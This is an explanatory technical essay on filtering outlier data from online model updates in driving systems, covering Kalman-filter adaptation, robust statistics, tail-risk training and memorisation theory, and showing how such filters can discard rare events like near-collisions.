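# Excluding outlier data from online model updates in driving: stability, security and the loss of rare events

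## What an online update is, and why rare driving events look like errors

An online update changes a model's parameters using data that arrives while the model is in use. In driving, the model might predict where the car ahead will be a moment from now, or how sharply the vehicle turns for a given steering angle. Updates let it adjust to a road, a load or a local style of driving that its original training did not cover. Many systems that update online skip any observation that looks too unusual, which keeps out readings from broken sensors, wrong labels and tampered data. But a near-collision also looks unusual, so a filter based only on unusualness will exclude it too. The difficulty is keeping out faults, which can damage the model, without losing rare events it could learn from.

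An outlier is an observation far from what one would expect given the model or the rest of the data, whatever the cause. A rare event is a real but infrequent driving situation, such as a near-collision or a flooded road. Many outliers are unrelated to anything on the road, and some rare events are not outliers. For example, if the car ahead slows gently before a flooded dip, a model that predicts that car's position may make almost no error.

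### The update cycle

Abuduweili and Liu (2019), in *Robust Online Model Adaptation by Extended Kalman Filter with Exponential Moving Average*, describe the online update cycle for models that predict the movement of vehicles and people. The model starts with parameters from ordinary training. At each time step, the algorithm compares the newly observed position with the prediction from the previous step, adjusts the parameters according to the error, and makes the next prediction. Nobody has to label the data, because the next sensor measurement provides the correct answer.

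Their basic update rule is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Kₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, y for the observation and ŷ for the prediction. The gain K sets how far each parameter moves per unit of error. It comes from the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, which here treats the network's parameters as the hidden quantity. The gain shrinks as the assumed measurement noise grows, but it does not depend on the error of the moment. An error a hundred times the usual size therefore moves the parameters a hundred times as far, and this is why one bad reading can do harm.

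Abuduweili and Liu guard against that with two thresholds on the size of the error. The algorithm updates once if the error is below the lower threshold, twice if it is between the two (a "hard" sample), and not at all if it is at or above the upper threshold (an "anomaly"). They reason that a sample with such a large error is probably an anomaly in the data distribution and may destabilise the model. They suggest setting the upper threshold between the 99.9th percentile and the maximum of the errors on a validation set (data held back from training), and consider it unnecessary if the data contain no noise.

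Under this rule, a sample just below the upper threshold counts double and a sample just above it doesn't count, so a driver who brakes slightly harder can turn the most instructive kind of sample into one the update ignores. The stated reason for excluding samples, that they are anomalies in the data distribution, applies to emergency stops as well as faults.

Even without the filter, an online learner would gradually lose what it learned from a rare event. The same algorithm includes a forgetting factor, λ, which multiplies the weight of every past sample at each step so that recent data count most. With an illustrative λ of 0.99, a sample has less than 1% of its original weight after 500 steps, which is 50 seconds at ten steps a second. Abuduweili and Liu describe online adaptation as a search for "local overfitting", which suits a model that has to follow the driver ahead for the next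 few seconds but is a poor way to remember something that happens once in years.

### In the vehicle or across the fleet

The longer memory comes from offline retraining, in which developers train a new version on collected data and test it before release. Whether a component is updated online or retrained offline depends largely on whether the system can get the right answer without human labelling. It can measure where another car is half a second after predicting its position. It can also measure how its own vehicle responds to the steering wheel, which openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, estimates as it drives. But it gets no such answer about whether a dark shape in a camera image was a pedestrian or a shadow. Networks that recognise objects, and the large networks that plan a path, are therefore normally retrained offline, although researchers have also tried updating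 camera models on unlabelled images.

Regulators have treated the two routes as different problems. Around the start of 2021, GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, heard that rules still had to address continuous learning in the individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet, according to session reports reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* records that by September 2022 the expert from OICA, the carmakers' international association, supported the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to a vehicle's type approval. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a document before the working party's parent body in November 2023 recommended that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, and that developers should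 validate systems before deployment.

A model that changes ten times a second has no fixed version to certify. Under such rules, online updates fit most easily into components whose adjustments stay within limits that the original approval already covers. Other updates go through the fleet. *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles* (2025), a trade-press article from All About Industries, describes this process under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles: manufacturers collect field data, look for anomalies in it and send out controlled updates over the air.

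Online updates leave much less time to check data than offline retraining does. Offline, an engineer can watch the video of a strange moment, compare the sensors and test the retrained model before any customer drives with it. In the vehicle, the parameters change within a fraction of a second and the filter may be the only check. This is a good case for a strict filter, but a much weaker one for letting the same filter decide which data the fleet keeps.

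### Where a filter can sit

The earliest point at which data can be excluded is before recording. *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek and colleagues, 2025) reports that test vehicles produce up to 20 gigabits of raw data a second. At that rate, a vehicle produces about 9 terabytes an hour, so some of the data has to be discarded. The paper's filter crops the objects out of each camera frame, turns each crop into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, and measures how far that list lies from the average of what the vehicle has already stored, relative to the usual spread. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the vehicle records the frame and adds the object to the stored data that defines what is normal. Otherwise it discards the frame.

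Reis and colleagues' recording filter discards data close to expectation, whereas Abuduweili and Liu discard data far from it. Each choice suits its purpose, since Reis and colleagues are building a varied training set and Abuduweili and Liu are protecting a running model. But the recording filter scores objects one at a time, so it can miss two ordinary cars on a collision course. It could also give a badly distorted image a high novelty score.

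Because labelling costs money, a developer may also filter out recordings with missing frames or contradictory sensor readings before labelling the rest. This is sensible, but an impact can shake a camera or disable a sensor, so the recording of a real crash may fail the same test as a corrupt file. The event is then lost unless the developer keeps the rejected recordings.

The third place to exclude data is immediately before the update, where Abuduweili and Liu put their upper threshold. The system has the observation and has computed its error, but it leaves the parameters unchanged. Trimming is a similar method that leaves out a fixed share of the examples, those with the largest errors, so it is directly relevant to tail risk, the average loss over the worst cases.

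Finally, the filter can keep the example but limit how far it moves the model, which is called clipping. If errors are capped at 1 metre, an error of 4 metres moves the parameters as far as an error of 1 metre would. This limits the damage from a single faulty reading, and a rare event still moves the model slightly in the right direction. But the cap applies to each update separately, so a sensor that stays broken for a minute can move the model by the maximum amount at every step.

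### Four causes of the same error

Suppose a model predicts where the car ahead will be in one second, assuming it holds its speed of 25 metres a second (about 56 mph). A second later, the car's measured position is 4 metres from the predicted one. At least four things could explain the difference.

The radar may have a sensor fault, such as picking up a reflection from a guard rail and reporting a distance 4 metres too short. The label may be wrong because the tracking software, which joins single detections into the path that serves as the right answer, has jumped to a car in the next lane, about 4 metres to the side. Someone may have planted the data, for instance by broadcasting a forged position over a radio link between vehicles to change how the model behaves. Or the driver ahead may have made an emergency stop. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for one second leaves a car 4 metres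 short of where constant speed would have taken it.

The error is 4 metres in all four cases, so a filter that uses only the size of the error treats them all the same. The direction of the error helps little, because the radar reflection and the emergency stop both put the car closer than predicted. An error measures the gap between a prediction and a record but doesn't show which of them is wrong. The model can learn something from the emergency stop, where the record is right, but it would learn something false from the other three cases, where the record is wrong.

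Distinguishing a rare event from a sensor error takes other evidence. A camera may show brake lights. Later readings can also help, because a false reflection often vanishes within a few readings, while a braking car keeps slowing. Much of this evidence arrives after the online learner has to update or skip, which is a reason to store the observation and decide later. The evidence is also less useful against planted data, because a capable attacker can forge a consistent sequence or keep each error small enough to pass the threshold.

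### How rare the events are

Crashes give the firmest measure of rarity because the authorities count them. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in the United States over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or one every 533,000 miles. Crashes killed 39,254 people that year, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. The death rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, and its November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually higher in the second half of the year, so the full-year figure may exceed 1.02.

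Drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) reported driving 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, an average of 30.9 mph. At that speed, the per-mile rates convert to one police-reported crash for every 17,300 hours of driving and, at the rate for early 2026, one death for every 3.2 million hours.

A vehicle that records its own driving will meet crashes somewhat more often than this, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit safety organisation, estimates that 23.3 million vehicles were in crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, compared with NHTSA's figure of 10.945 million. The table gives the intervals for a single vehicle. Its last column assumes that each crash and the approach to it take up ten seconds of recording.

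| A vehicle's involvement in... (US, 2024) | Miles between events | Hours between events | Share of recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| any crash, including unreported (NSC estimate) | 141,000 | 4,600 | 1 part in 1.6 million |
| a police-reported crash (NHTSA) | 301,000 | 9,700 | 1 part in 3.5 million |
| a fatal crash (NHTSA) | 59 million | 1.9 million | 1 part in 690 million |

The hours are approximate because the AAA Foundation relies on what people remember of the previous day's driving, and its national total of 2.95 trillion miles is about 10% below the official mileage. Someone who drives the average distance takes about 26 years to cover 301,000 miles.

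These shares are tiny compared with what a typical filter skips. An upper threshold at the 99.9th percentile skips one moment in a thousand, or 3.6 seconds in every hour, if errors on the road resemble those in the validation set. Between one police-reported crash and the next, the filter would skip nearly ten hours of a vehicle's driving, and the crash would account for ten seconds of that. A developer who looks only at average error could lose all ten seconds without noticing, and one who wants to recover them has to find them among many glitches and oddities.

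Near-collisions, which these crash statistics leave out, must be more common than crashes, so the table overstates how rare useful events are, though it is hard to say by how much. These events are also scarce before any filter acts. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the available driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They modelled how imperfectly rational drivers act in order to estimate the probability of rare events and generate new situations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that most driving data contain little information about safety-critical events, and that the amount of data a developer needs often grows dramatically as the events become rarer. A filter that removes some of these events makes them rarer still in the data that reach the model.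 If it removes half of them, the fleet has to drive twice as far for the model to learn from the same number.

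## Statistical theory: what is lost when the largest errors are dropped

Statisticians have worked on protecting estimates from extreme values since at least 1960, and their results show why a model that learns while driving needs some protection. The same mathematics also shows the drawback of dropping the largest errors. These errors make up tail risk, so dropping them can make a model look more accurate while its worst failures remain.

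### How far one bad value can move an estimate

Suppose a learner estimates a quantity from five readings: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean and the median are both 1.0. If a fault changes the last reading to 101.2, the mean rises to 21, and if it changes the reading to 1,001.2, the mean rises to 201. The median stays at 1.0 in both cases.

The breakdown point measures this difference. It is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move an estimate without limit. A single value can do this to the mean, however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The median's is one half. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (Shankar, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) notes that outlier-robust methods only make sense when less than half of the data are bad. If more than half were bad, the good readings would look like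 the outliers.

Any model that a developer fits by minimising squared errors has the same weakness, because the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the data. The Huber loss, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, reduces the influence of large errors without ignoring them. Shankar and colleagues write it as

ρ(x) = x² if x < k

ρ(x) = 2kx − k² if x ≥ k

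where x is the size of the error and k is a threshold. Below k this is the ordinary squared error. Above k the loss grows in a straight line, so its slope, which sets how hard an example pulls on the model, stays at 2k. Reducing the Huber loss step by step is therefore the same as clipping each error at k. With k at 0.5, the Huber estimate from the five readings is 1.075, whether the bad reading is 101.2 or 1,001.2.

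Trimming the worst 20% of the five readings removes the bad one, and averaging the other four gives an estimate of 0.95. The breakdown point of trimming equals the share it removes, up to one half, because at least one bad reading remains if the share of bad readings is larger than the share trimmed. A developer therefore has to know or guess in advance how much of the data is bad.

In a model with many parameters, capping the error doesn't fully limit how far an update moves the parameters, because the update also depends on how sensitive the prediction is to them. An unusual input can make that sensitivity very large. Developers can instead clip the gradient, which combines the error with the sensitivity.

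*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in dividing protections for online learners into two families. Detect-and-reject methods assume that outliers contain no useful information and give them zero weight. Compensation-based methods keep each observation but reduce its influence. One of the paper's compensation rules multiplies the weight of an observation with error e by 1/(1 + e²/c²), where c is a soft threshold.

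The table shows how far each rule moves a model, in multiples of the movement that an error of 1 causes without protection. The threshold is 3 throughout, and the figures for smooth down-weighting assume that each update is small.

| Rule | Error of 1 | Error of 3 | Error of 4 | Error of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| Clipping (Huber loss) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Smooth down-weighting | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
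| Hard threshold | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Smooth down-weighting keeps every observation in principle, but an error of 100 moves the model only a tenth as far as an ordinary error of 1. For a near-collision with a very large error, this is close to rejection, and of the three protections only clipping would leave it with a noticeable effect. All three depend heavily on the threshold, and *Robust Filtering* (2025), a thesis on such methods, describes the choice of a rejection threshold as mostly subjective.

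### How well rejection works when outliers are worthless

Shankar and colleagues simulated the path of a moving object, corrupted 10% of 1,000 position readings, and tested how well several methods could estimate the normal noise in the readings. They compared each method with an ideal one that was given the list of bad readings. When the bad readings lay in a distant cluster, the error of ordinary fitting was 83 times that of the ideal method. The Huber loss reduced this to 10.6 times and trimming to 4.9 times, even though trimming was given the true share of outliers. The error of a new method that flags outliers and rejects them completely was within 2% of the ideal method's.

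Protection against outliers increased the error on clean data, where ordinary fitting matched the ideal method and the Huber method's error was 2.9 times as large. Rejection also missed many moderate faults, catching only about 40% of the smallest outliers in a test with several sizes.

These simulations strongly support rejecting faults, but they include nothing like a near-collision. The researchers created the outliers by displacing readings at random, so the outliers held no information about the object. They left "innovation outliers", which are real jumps in the object's state that also affect later readings, for future research. An emergency stop is an innovation outlier because the car actually slows down, which changes every later position.

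Online learning theory has a similar gap. In *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) study regret only on the rounds that are not outliers. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. If an adversary chooses k outliers, a simple filter on extreme gradients adds regret proportional to k, and they prove that no method can do better in general. The filter therefore works well if outliers are a vanishing share of all rounds. It can also handle a constant share if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the outliers are its most extreme part, though successive moments on a road are far from independent.

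Leaving outliers out of the score makes sense if all of them are corrupt. But if some are near-collisions, a learner could score very well and still fail at every near-collision.

### The part of the average that trimming leaves out

Sort all cases by the model's loss, and let a be the share with the largest losses. The mean loss then splits exactly into two parts:

mean loss = (1 − a) × mean loss of the kept cases + a × tail risk

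Tail risk, here the average loss over the worst share a of cases, is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. For example, if eight of ten losses are 1, one is 2 and one is 9, the mean is 1.9. With a at 20%, the kept cases average 1.0 and the tail risk is 5.5. Weighting these two averages by their shares gives the mean again, 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.9.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use an equivalent formula that a training algorithm can minimise directly:

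CVaR = minimum over η of [η + (1/a) × mean of max(loss − η, 0)]

The best η is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest, which is 1 in the example. The two largest losses exceed it by 1 and 8, so the average excess over all ten cases is 0.9, and 1 + 0.9/0.2 = 5.5.

Trimming minimises only the mean loss on the kept cases. Suppose a developer drops the worst 0.1% of cases and compares two models. Model A has a loss of 1.00 on the kept cases and 100 on the dropped ones. Model B has a loss of 1.01 on the kept cases and 20 on the dropped ones. Over all cases, B has the lower average loss, 1.029 against 1.099, and its loss on the dropped cases is one-fifth of A's. But a developer who compares only the kept cases would choose A.

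Trimming during training can make this worse. The algorithm reselects the excluded cases as the parameters change, so it can lower its objective by letting its errors on a few cases grow much larger, as long as those cases stay within the share it drops.

Safety depends heavily on the largest errors because harm doesn't grow in proportion to error. A thousand position errors of 10 centimetres in ordinary driving add up to 100 metres, 25 times a single error of 4 metres, but only the 4-metre error is likely to cause a crash. Even an untrimmed mean can therefore give too little weight to the worst cases.

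A developer could minimise tail risk instead of mean loss. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call this the opposite of robust estimation, since it concentrates training on the largest losses, where corrupt data tend to collect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) attributes the conflict to timing. Worst-case training is pessimistic because it assumes that conditions may change after the developer has chosen a model, while robust statistics is optimistic because it assumes that the damage is already in the data and can be undone by cleaning. A driving model faces both corrupt training data and possible changes in conditions after it is chosen.

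### A million moments

A hypothetical driving record contains 1,000,000 moments. The model's error is 1 in 999,000 of them and 100 in the other 1,000, of which 900 are sensor faults and 100 are near-collisions. The mean error is 1.099.

Dropping the largest 0.1% of errors removes 1,000 moments, including every near-collision. The reported mean falls by 9%, to 1.0, even though the model hasn't changed. Keeping all the errors is also a problem, because faults outnumber near-collisions nine to one and a model that trains on the large errors would learn mostly from faults. Minimising tail risk over the worst 0.1% would make this worse, because it would give those 1,000 moments all the weight.

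Now suppose the system checks a second signal whenever the error is large, such as a sensor's self-test or a comparison with the camera. If this signal flags 95% of faults and 5% of near-collisions, dropping the flagged moments leaves 45 faults and 95 near-collisions.

| Rule | Ordinary moments | Faults | Near-collisions | Reported mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 999,000 | 900 | 100 | 1.099 |
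| Drop the largest 0.1% | 999,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Drop large errors that the second signal flags | 999,000 | 45 | 95 | 1.014 |

The reported mean is a poor measure of which rule is best, because the rule that keeps 95 near-collisions scores slightly worse on it than the rule that keeps none.

The second signal helps because it is 19 times as likely to clear a near-collision as it is to clear a fault (95% against 5%). For a large error that the signal clears, the odds of being real rise from 1:9 to 19:9, or about two to one. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If the signal still flagged 5% of real events, it would have to catch more than about 89% of faults for near-collisions to outnumber the remaining faults. If it caught 95% of faults but there were 9,000 to begin with, 450 would remain, nearly five for every remaining near-collision.

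The signal must also stay reliable during real near-collisions, when the sensors may be disturbed. If it flagged half of these events, 50 would remain alongside the 45 faults.

### Why fitting rare examples can be necessary

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why even a hundred strange moments in a million can be worth learning from. Feldman wanted to explain why successful image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and wrongly labelled ones, when classical theory suggests they should ignore such cases.

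Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Images of pedestrians, for example, might include people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders and people in costumes. The distribution is long-tailed because a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. In a dataset, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. A model that can't work out the label of such a singleton from the other data has to memorise it, meaning that the model labels the example correctly if trained on it and probably wouldn't otherwise.

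How much memorising an example helps depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the frequency is around 1/n, a similar case has a fair chance of appearing again, and learning the one example improves accuracy on all such cases. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the example is practically worthless. The learner can't tell the frequency from a single example, so to avoid missing the useful singletons it has to fit the worthless ones as well. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, extends the point to mislabelled samples, which are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful samples of rare subpopulations.

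Feldman also calculates the cost of not fitting singletons:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is an average over the frequencies it might have. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

For a standard long-tailed case, he takes 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a dataset of n = 50,000 examples, about 17% are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. Each singleton the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error, so getting them all wrong would add about 8 percentage points. A model that guesses among ten classes gets a tenth of them right, so its error is about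 7 points above the best achievable error of about 15%. With two classes, its error is 4 points above the best achievable error of 8.5%.

Knowing the subpopulations' frequencies would remove most of the problem. In another of Feldman's examples, half the data come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n and half from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n². A learner that fits only half of its dataset has an error more than 13 points above the optimum. A learner that knew which subpopulations were very rare could skip them, adding at most 1/n to its error. The second signal in the million-moment example helps in the same way, by providing information that the data alone cannot.

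The theory rests on several assumptions, and some fit driving better than others.

Ignoring singletons raises error appreciably only if the tail contains many subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman proves that if there are none in this range, the increase is negligible, even when the dataset contains many singletons. For a fleet, the events most worth keeping are therefore those that occur about once in a training set, and an event that will never recur adds nothing to average accuracy.

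Feldman's argument for fitting an example also requires the recorded label to be more likely to be right than any other, and leaving the example unfitted does less harm as the margin between their probabilities narrows. This restriction is serious in the million-moment example, where only one large error in ten is real. If every fault produced a wrong label, the theory would give no reason to fit the large errors. After the second signal, 68% of those that remain are real. With two possible labels, the margin is then 0.68 − 0.32, or 0.36, so the argument for fitting them has about a third of its full strength. In this sense, the theory supports sorting the outliers before training on them rather than keeping them all.

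Feldman's theory applies only if learning one example improves predictions for others in the same subpopulation. Feldman shows this for some simple methods and argues that it probably holds for deep neural networks. It is less certain for a small online model, which may have too few parameters to fit a rare event without getting worse at something else. An online model with a forgetting factor also gradually forgets each example, so the theory is mainly relevant to what a fleet should store for offline retraining.

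Feldman counts every mistake equally. If a mistake in a near-collision does more harm than one on an empty road, his figures understate the harm of ignoring the tail.

Later work has mostly supported the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that deleting memorised examples lowered accuracy on standard image datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. In driving, this could help with a cyclist on a flooded road when the training data showed cyclists and flooded roads only separately. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors can harm a model when the data are very noisy, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

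### Combining outlier robustness with tail risk

Minimising tail risk can overweight faults, and trimming can discard rare events. One compromise is to drop a very small share of the largest errors and then minimise the tail risk of the rest. Zhai and colleagues developed this approach and called it DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation).

They began by showing that outliers cause much of the trouble with tail-risk training. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, tail-risk training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated. After they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples by repeatedly deleting those with the largest losses, tail-risk training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but tail-risk training became poor and unstable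 again.

DORO works on one batch of examples at a time. It computes their losses, drops the fraction ε with the largest losses, and updates the model to reduce the tail risk of the rest. Because it chooses which examples to drop separately for each batch, an example dropped from one batch can still be used in a later one. Zhai and colleagues note that this also makes DORO usable on data that arrive in sequence, unlike methods that repeatedly clean a dataset and retrain.

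The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group in each of three datasets, using the CVaR version of the methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tail-risk training | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain over tail-risk training is clearest on CelebA. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. Concentrating on the tail also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% to 82.8% with tail-risk training.

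The results were sensitive to ε. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose as DORO dropped more data, peaked at 0.5%, and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8%, so there is little room between removing the noise and removing the group. Zhai and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using a validation set with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. The equivalent in driving would be a validation set in which someone had already found and labelled the near-collisions.

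DORO can separate faults from rare events only if the faults have larger errors. In the million-moment example, it would need to drop at least 0.09% of the data to remove all 900 faults. But all 1,000 large errors are equal, so which 900 it dropped would be arbitrary. On average, 90 faults and 10 near-collisions would remain, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. If the faults had errors of 1,000 instead of 100, it would remove exactly the faults and keep every near-collision. If the near-collisions had the larger errors, it would remove all of them before any faults.

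The theoretical guarantee is also weak for very rare events. Zhai and colleagues prove that the average loss on the worst-served group is no greater than the larger of two quantities. One is three times the loss that DORO minimises, and the other is

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the share of the smallest group in the clean data and σ² is a bound on the mean squared loss. Because α is in the denominator, the guarantee loosens as the group gets rarer. In the million-moment example, α is about 0.0001, ε is 0.0009 and σ is at least 1.41. The formula then gives about 1,270, whereas the error in near-collisions is already only 100. The guarantee is true but has no practical value here.

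Later researchers have sought stronger theoretical guarantees for the combination. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of robust training and proves a convergence result, provided that the filter removes the destabilising effect of the outliers. Li and colleagues criticise DORO because its training algorithm is not guaranteed to find a good solution. They treat corruption in the training data and later changes in conditions as separate problems, and give an efficient algorithm whose error is at most proportional to √ε even if an adversary has replaced a share ε of the data.

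That result covers models that apply a simple loss to a weighted sum of the inputs, so it doesn't extend to deep networks. It may also be too coarse for very rare events. When ε is 0.0009, √ε is 0.03, while the 100 near-collisions in the million-moment example add only 0.01 to the mean error. Unless the constants in the bound are small, a model could ignore the near-collisions completely and still satisfy the bound. The method guards against changed conditions by penalising large weights, which doesn't make near-collisions already in the data count for more.

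### How a threshold can confirm itself

All these examples filter data from fixed conditions. An online learner also has to cope with changing conditions, and a fixed error threshold can prevent it from doing so.

Suppose a model learns how quickly the car slows for a given brake pressure. On dry roads it predicts 8 metres per second squared, and it skips any observation more than 3 away from its prediction. The car then reaches an icy road, where the same pressure gives only 2. The error is 6, so the filter rejects the observation and the parameters stay the same. The same thing happens with every later observation on the ice, so the model never updates. In the log, this looks like a long run of sensor faults, and there are no accepted observations from the icy road to show otherwise.

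Abuduweili and Liu's upper threshold has this property in principle. A positioning filter can similarly keep rejecting correct satellite fixes once its estimate has drifted too far.

Clipping avoids the trap. If the model caps each error at 3 and corrects a tenth of the capped error at each step, its estimate moves by 0.3 at a time until it reaches 5, and then by smaller amounts. It comes within 0.5 of the right value after 28 observations, or 2.8 seconds of braking at ten observations a second. If the road instead became icy evenly over a minute, the same model with a hard threshold would stay within about 0.1 of the true value and reject nothing. The threshold stops the model from adapting only when the change is abrupt, which is when the driver most needs it to adapt.

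A threshold can also tighten over time if the filter estimates the normal spread of the data from the readings it has accepted. With normally distributed readings and a limit of two standard deviations, the filter should reject about 5% of good readings. But the accepted readings have a smaller spread than the full set, so the limit shrinks and the filter rejects more. The limit settles at about 1.45 true standard deviations, where the filter rejects about 15% of good readings. With a limit of three standard deviations, the effect is slight.

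A Kalman filter with a gate is less rigid, because it compares each error with the filter's own estimate of uncertainty. Shankar and colleagues report that developers typically set the gate to reject 1% of good readings, but that in their own experience it rejects more. They describe a cascade in which a rejected reading doesn't correct the estimate, so the next prediction is worse and the next good reading may also be rejected.

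Their remedy is to double the variance of the estimate after each rejection, which widens the gate until the filter accepts a reading again. In the ice example, the limit has to widen from 3 to 6, which takes two doublings if nearly all of the predicted spread comes from uncertainty about the estimate, and more if much of it comes from measurement noise. A larger multiplier would widen the gate faster, but it would also make the filter more vulnerable to several faults in a row, because it may begin to accept the faults and then reject the good readings that follow.

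Robustness to outliers therefore conflicts with adaptation to change when a large error arrives. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) develops one method for data with outliers and another for data that change both abruptly and gradually. A system that may encounter both outliers and changes has to tell them apart, and the number of consecutive rejections can help. If good readings fail a 1% test independently of one another, the chance that five in a row will fail is 1 in 10 billion. After five rejections, it is far more likely that the road has changed or the sensor has broken. The count doesn't show which, so a system that resets its model on the count alone would adapt to a stuck sensor as quickly as to ice.

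## Experiments with motion and vehicle models that learn while driving

In experiments on driving data, online updates usually lower a model's average prediction error. There is much less evidence on the effect of skipping outliers. The rule that Abuduweili and Liu proposed in 2019 reduced the average error slightly, but they didn't measure how much of the improvement came from skipping. When other researchers let a learning model control a simulated vehicle, it became dangerous because it forgot ordinary driving. A filter on large errors is not designed to prevent such forgetting.

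### No update, one update or two

Abuduweili and Liu's network predicts a vehicle's next 50 positions from its last 20 and features of its surroundings. It predicts these positions one at a time, and the online update uses only the error in the first, because that is the only one that can be compared with the next observation.

The parameters move by the error times the gain K, and three equations determine the gain:

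Hₜ = ∂f/∂θ

Kₜ = Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ (HₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ + σᵣI)⁻¹

Pₜ = (Pₜ₋₁ − KₜHₜPₜ₋₁ + σ_qI) / λ

H measures how sensitive the one-step prediction f is to each parameter, and P is the algorithm's uncertainty about the parameters. The constants σᵣ and σ_q are the assumed noise in the measurements and in the parameters, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the forgetting factor.

Suppose the model has one parameter, with H, P and σᵣ equal to 1 and σ_q equal to 0. The gain K is one half, so an error of 1 moves the parameter by 0.5. The update also reduces P, so the next gain is only about a third. Without forgetting, the gain would keep falling towards zero and the model would almost stop learning. With the forgetting factor λ at 0.99, the gain settles at 0.01.

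The algorithm then runs this update once, twice or not at all, depending on the size of the one-step error. On the second pass, it recalculates the prediction with the new parameters and corrects part of the remaining error. In the one-parameter example, the first pass removes half of the error, and the second brings the total removed to about two-thirds. Abuduweili and Liu stop at two passes because they found that a large number made the model overfit to past data.

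To set the thresholds, a developer runs the model on the validation set with one update per sample and records every error. The developer then sets the lower threshold between the 50th and 95th percentiles of those errors, so that between 5% and 50% of the samples count twice. The upper threshold is at the 99.9th percentile or higher and excludes at most 0.1% of the samples. These percentages apply to later data if its errors resemble those in the validation set.

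Abuduweili and Liu treat the skipped samples as probable anomalies but don't report checking whether they were faults. A skipped sample also leaves P unchanged, so the estimated uncertainty in the parameters doesn't grow during a run of rejections. After an abrupt change, as in the example of the icy road, the threshold could therefore keep rejecting samples because the model hasn't learned from those already rejected.

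### The test on US-101 traffic

Abuduweili and Liu tested the method on 100 recordings of traffic on US 101, a California freeway, from the widely used public dataset NGSIM. They split the recordings at random into 80 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. After offline training, the network adapted some of its parameters as it processed the test recordings. The table gives the squared error of the predicted paths.

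| Method | Squared error (m²) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.559 |
| Kalman-style update, every sample once | 2.157 |
| Kalman-style update, every sample twice | 2.136 |
| Kalman-style update, none, one or two at random | 2.140 |
| Kalman-style update, none, one or two by size of error | 2.122 |
| Kalman-style update, once, with smoothed uncertainty | 2.123 |
| Full method | 2.092 |

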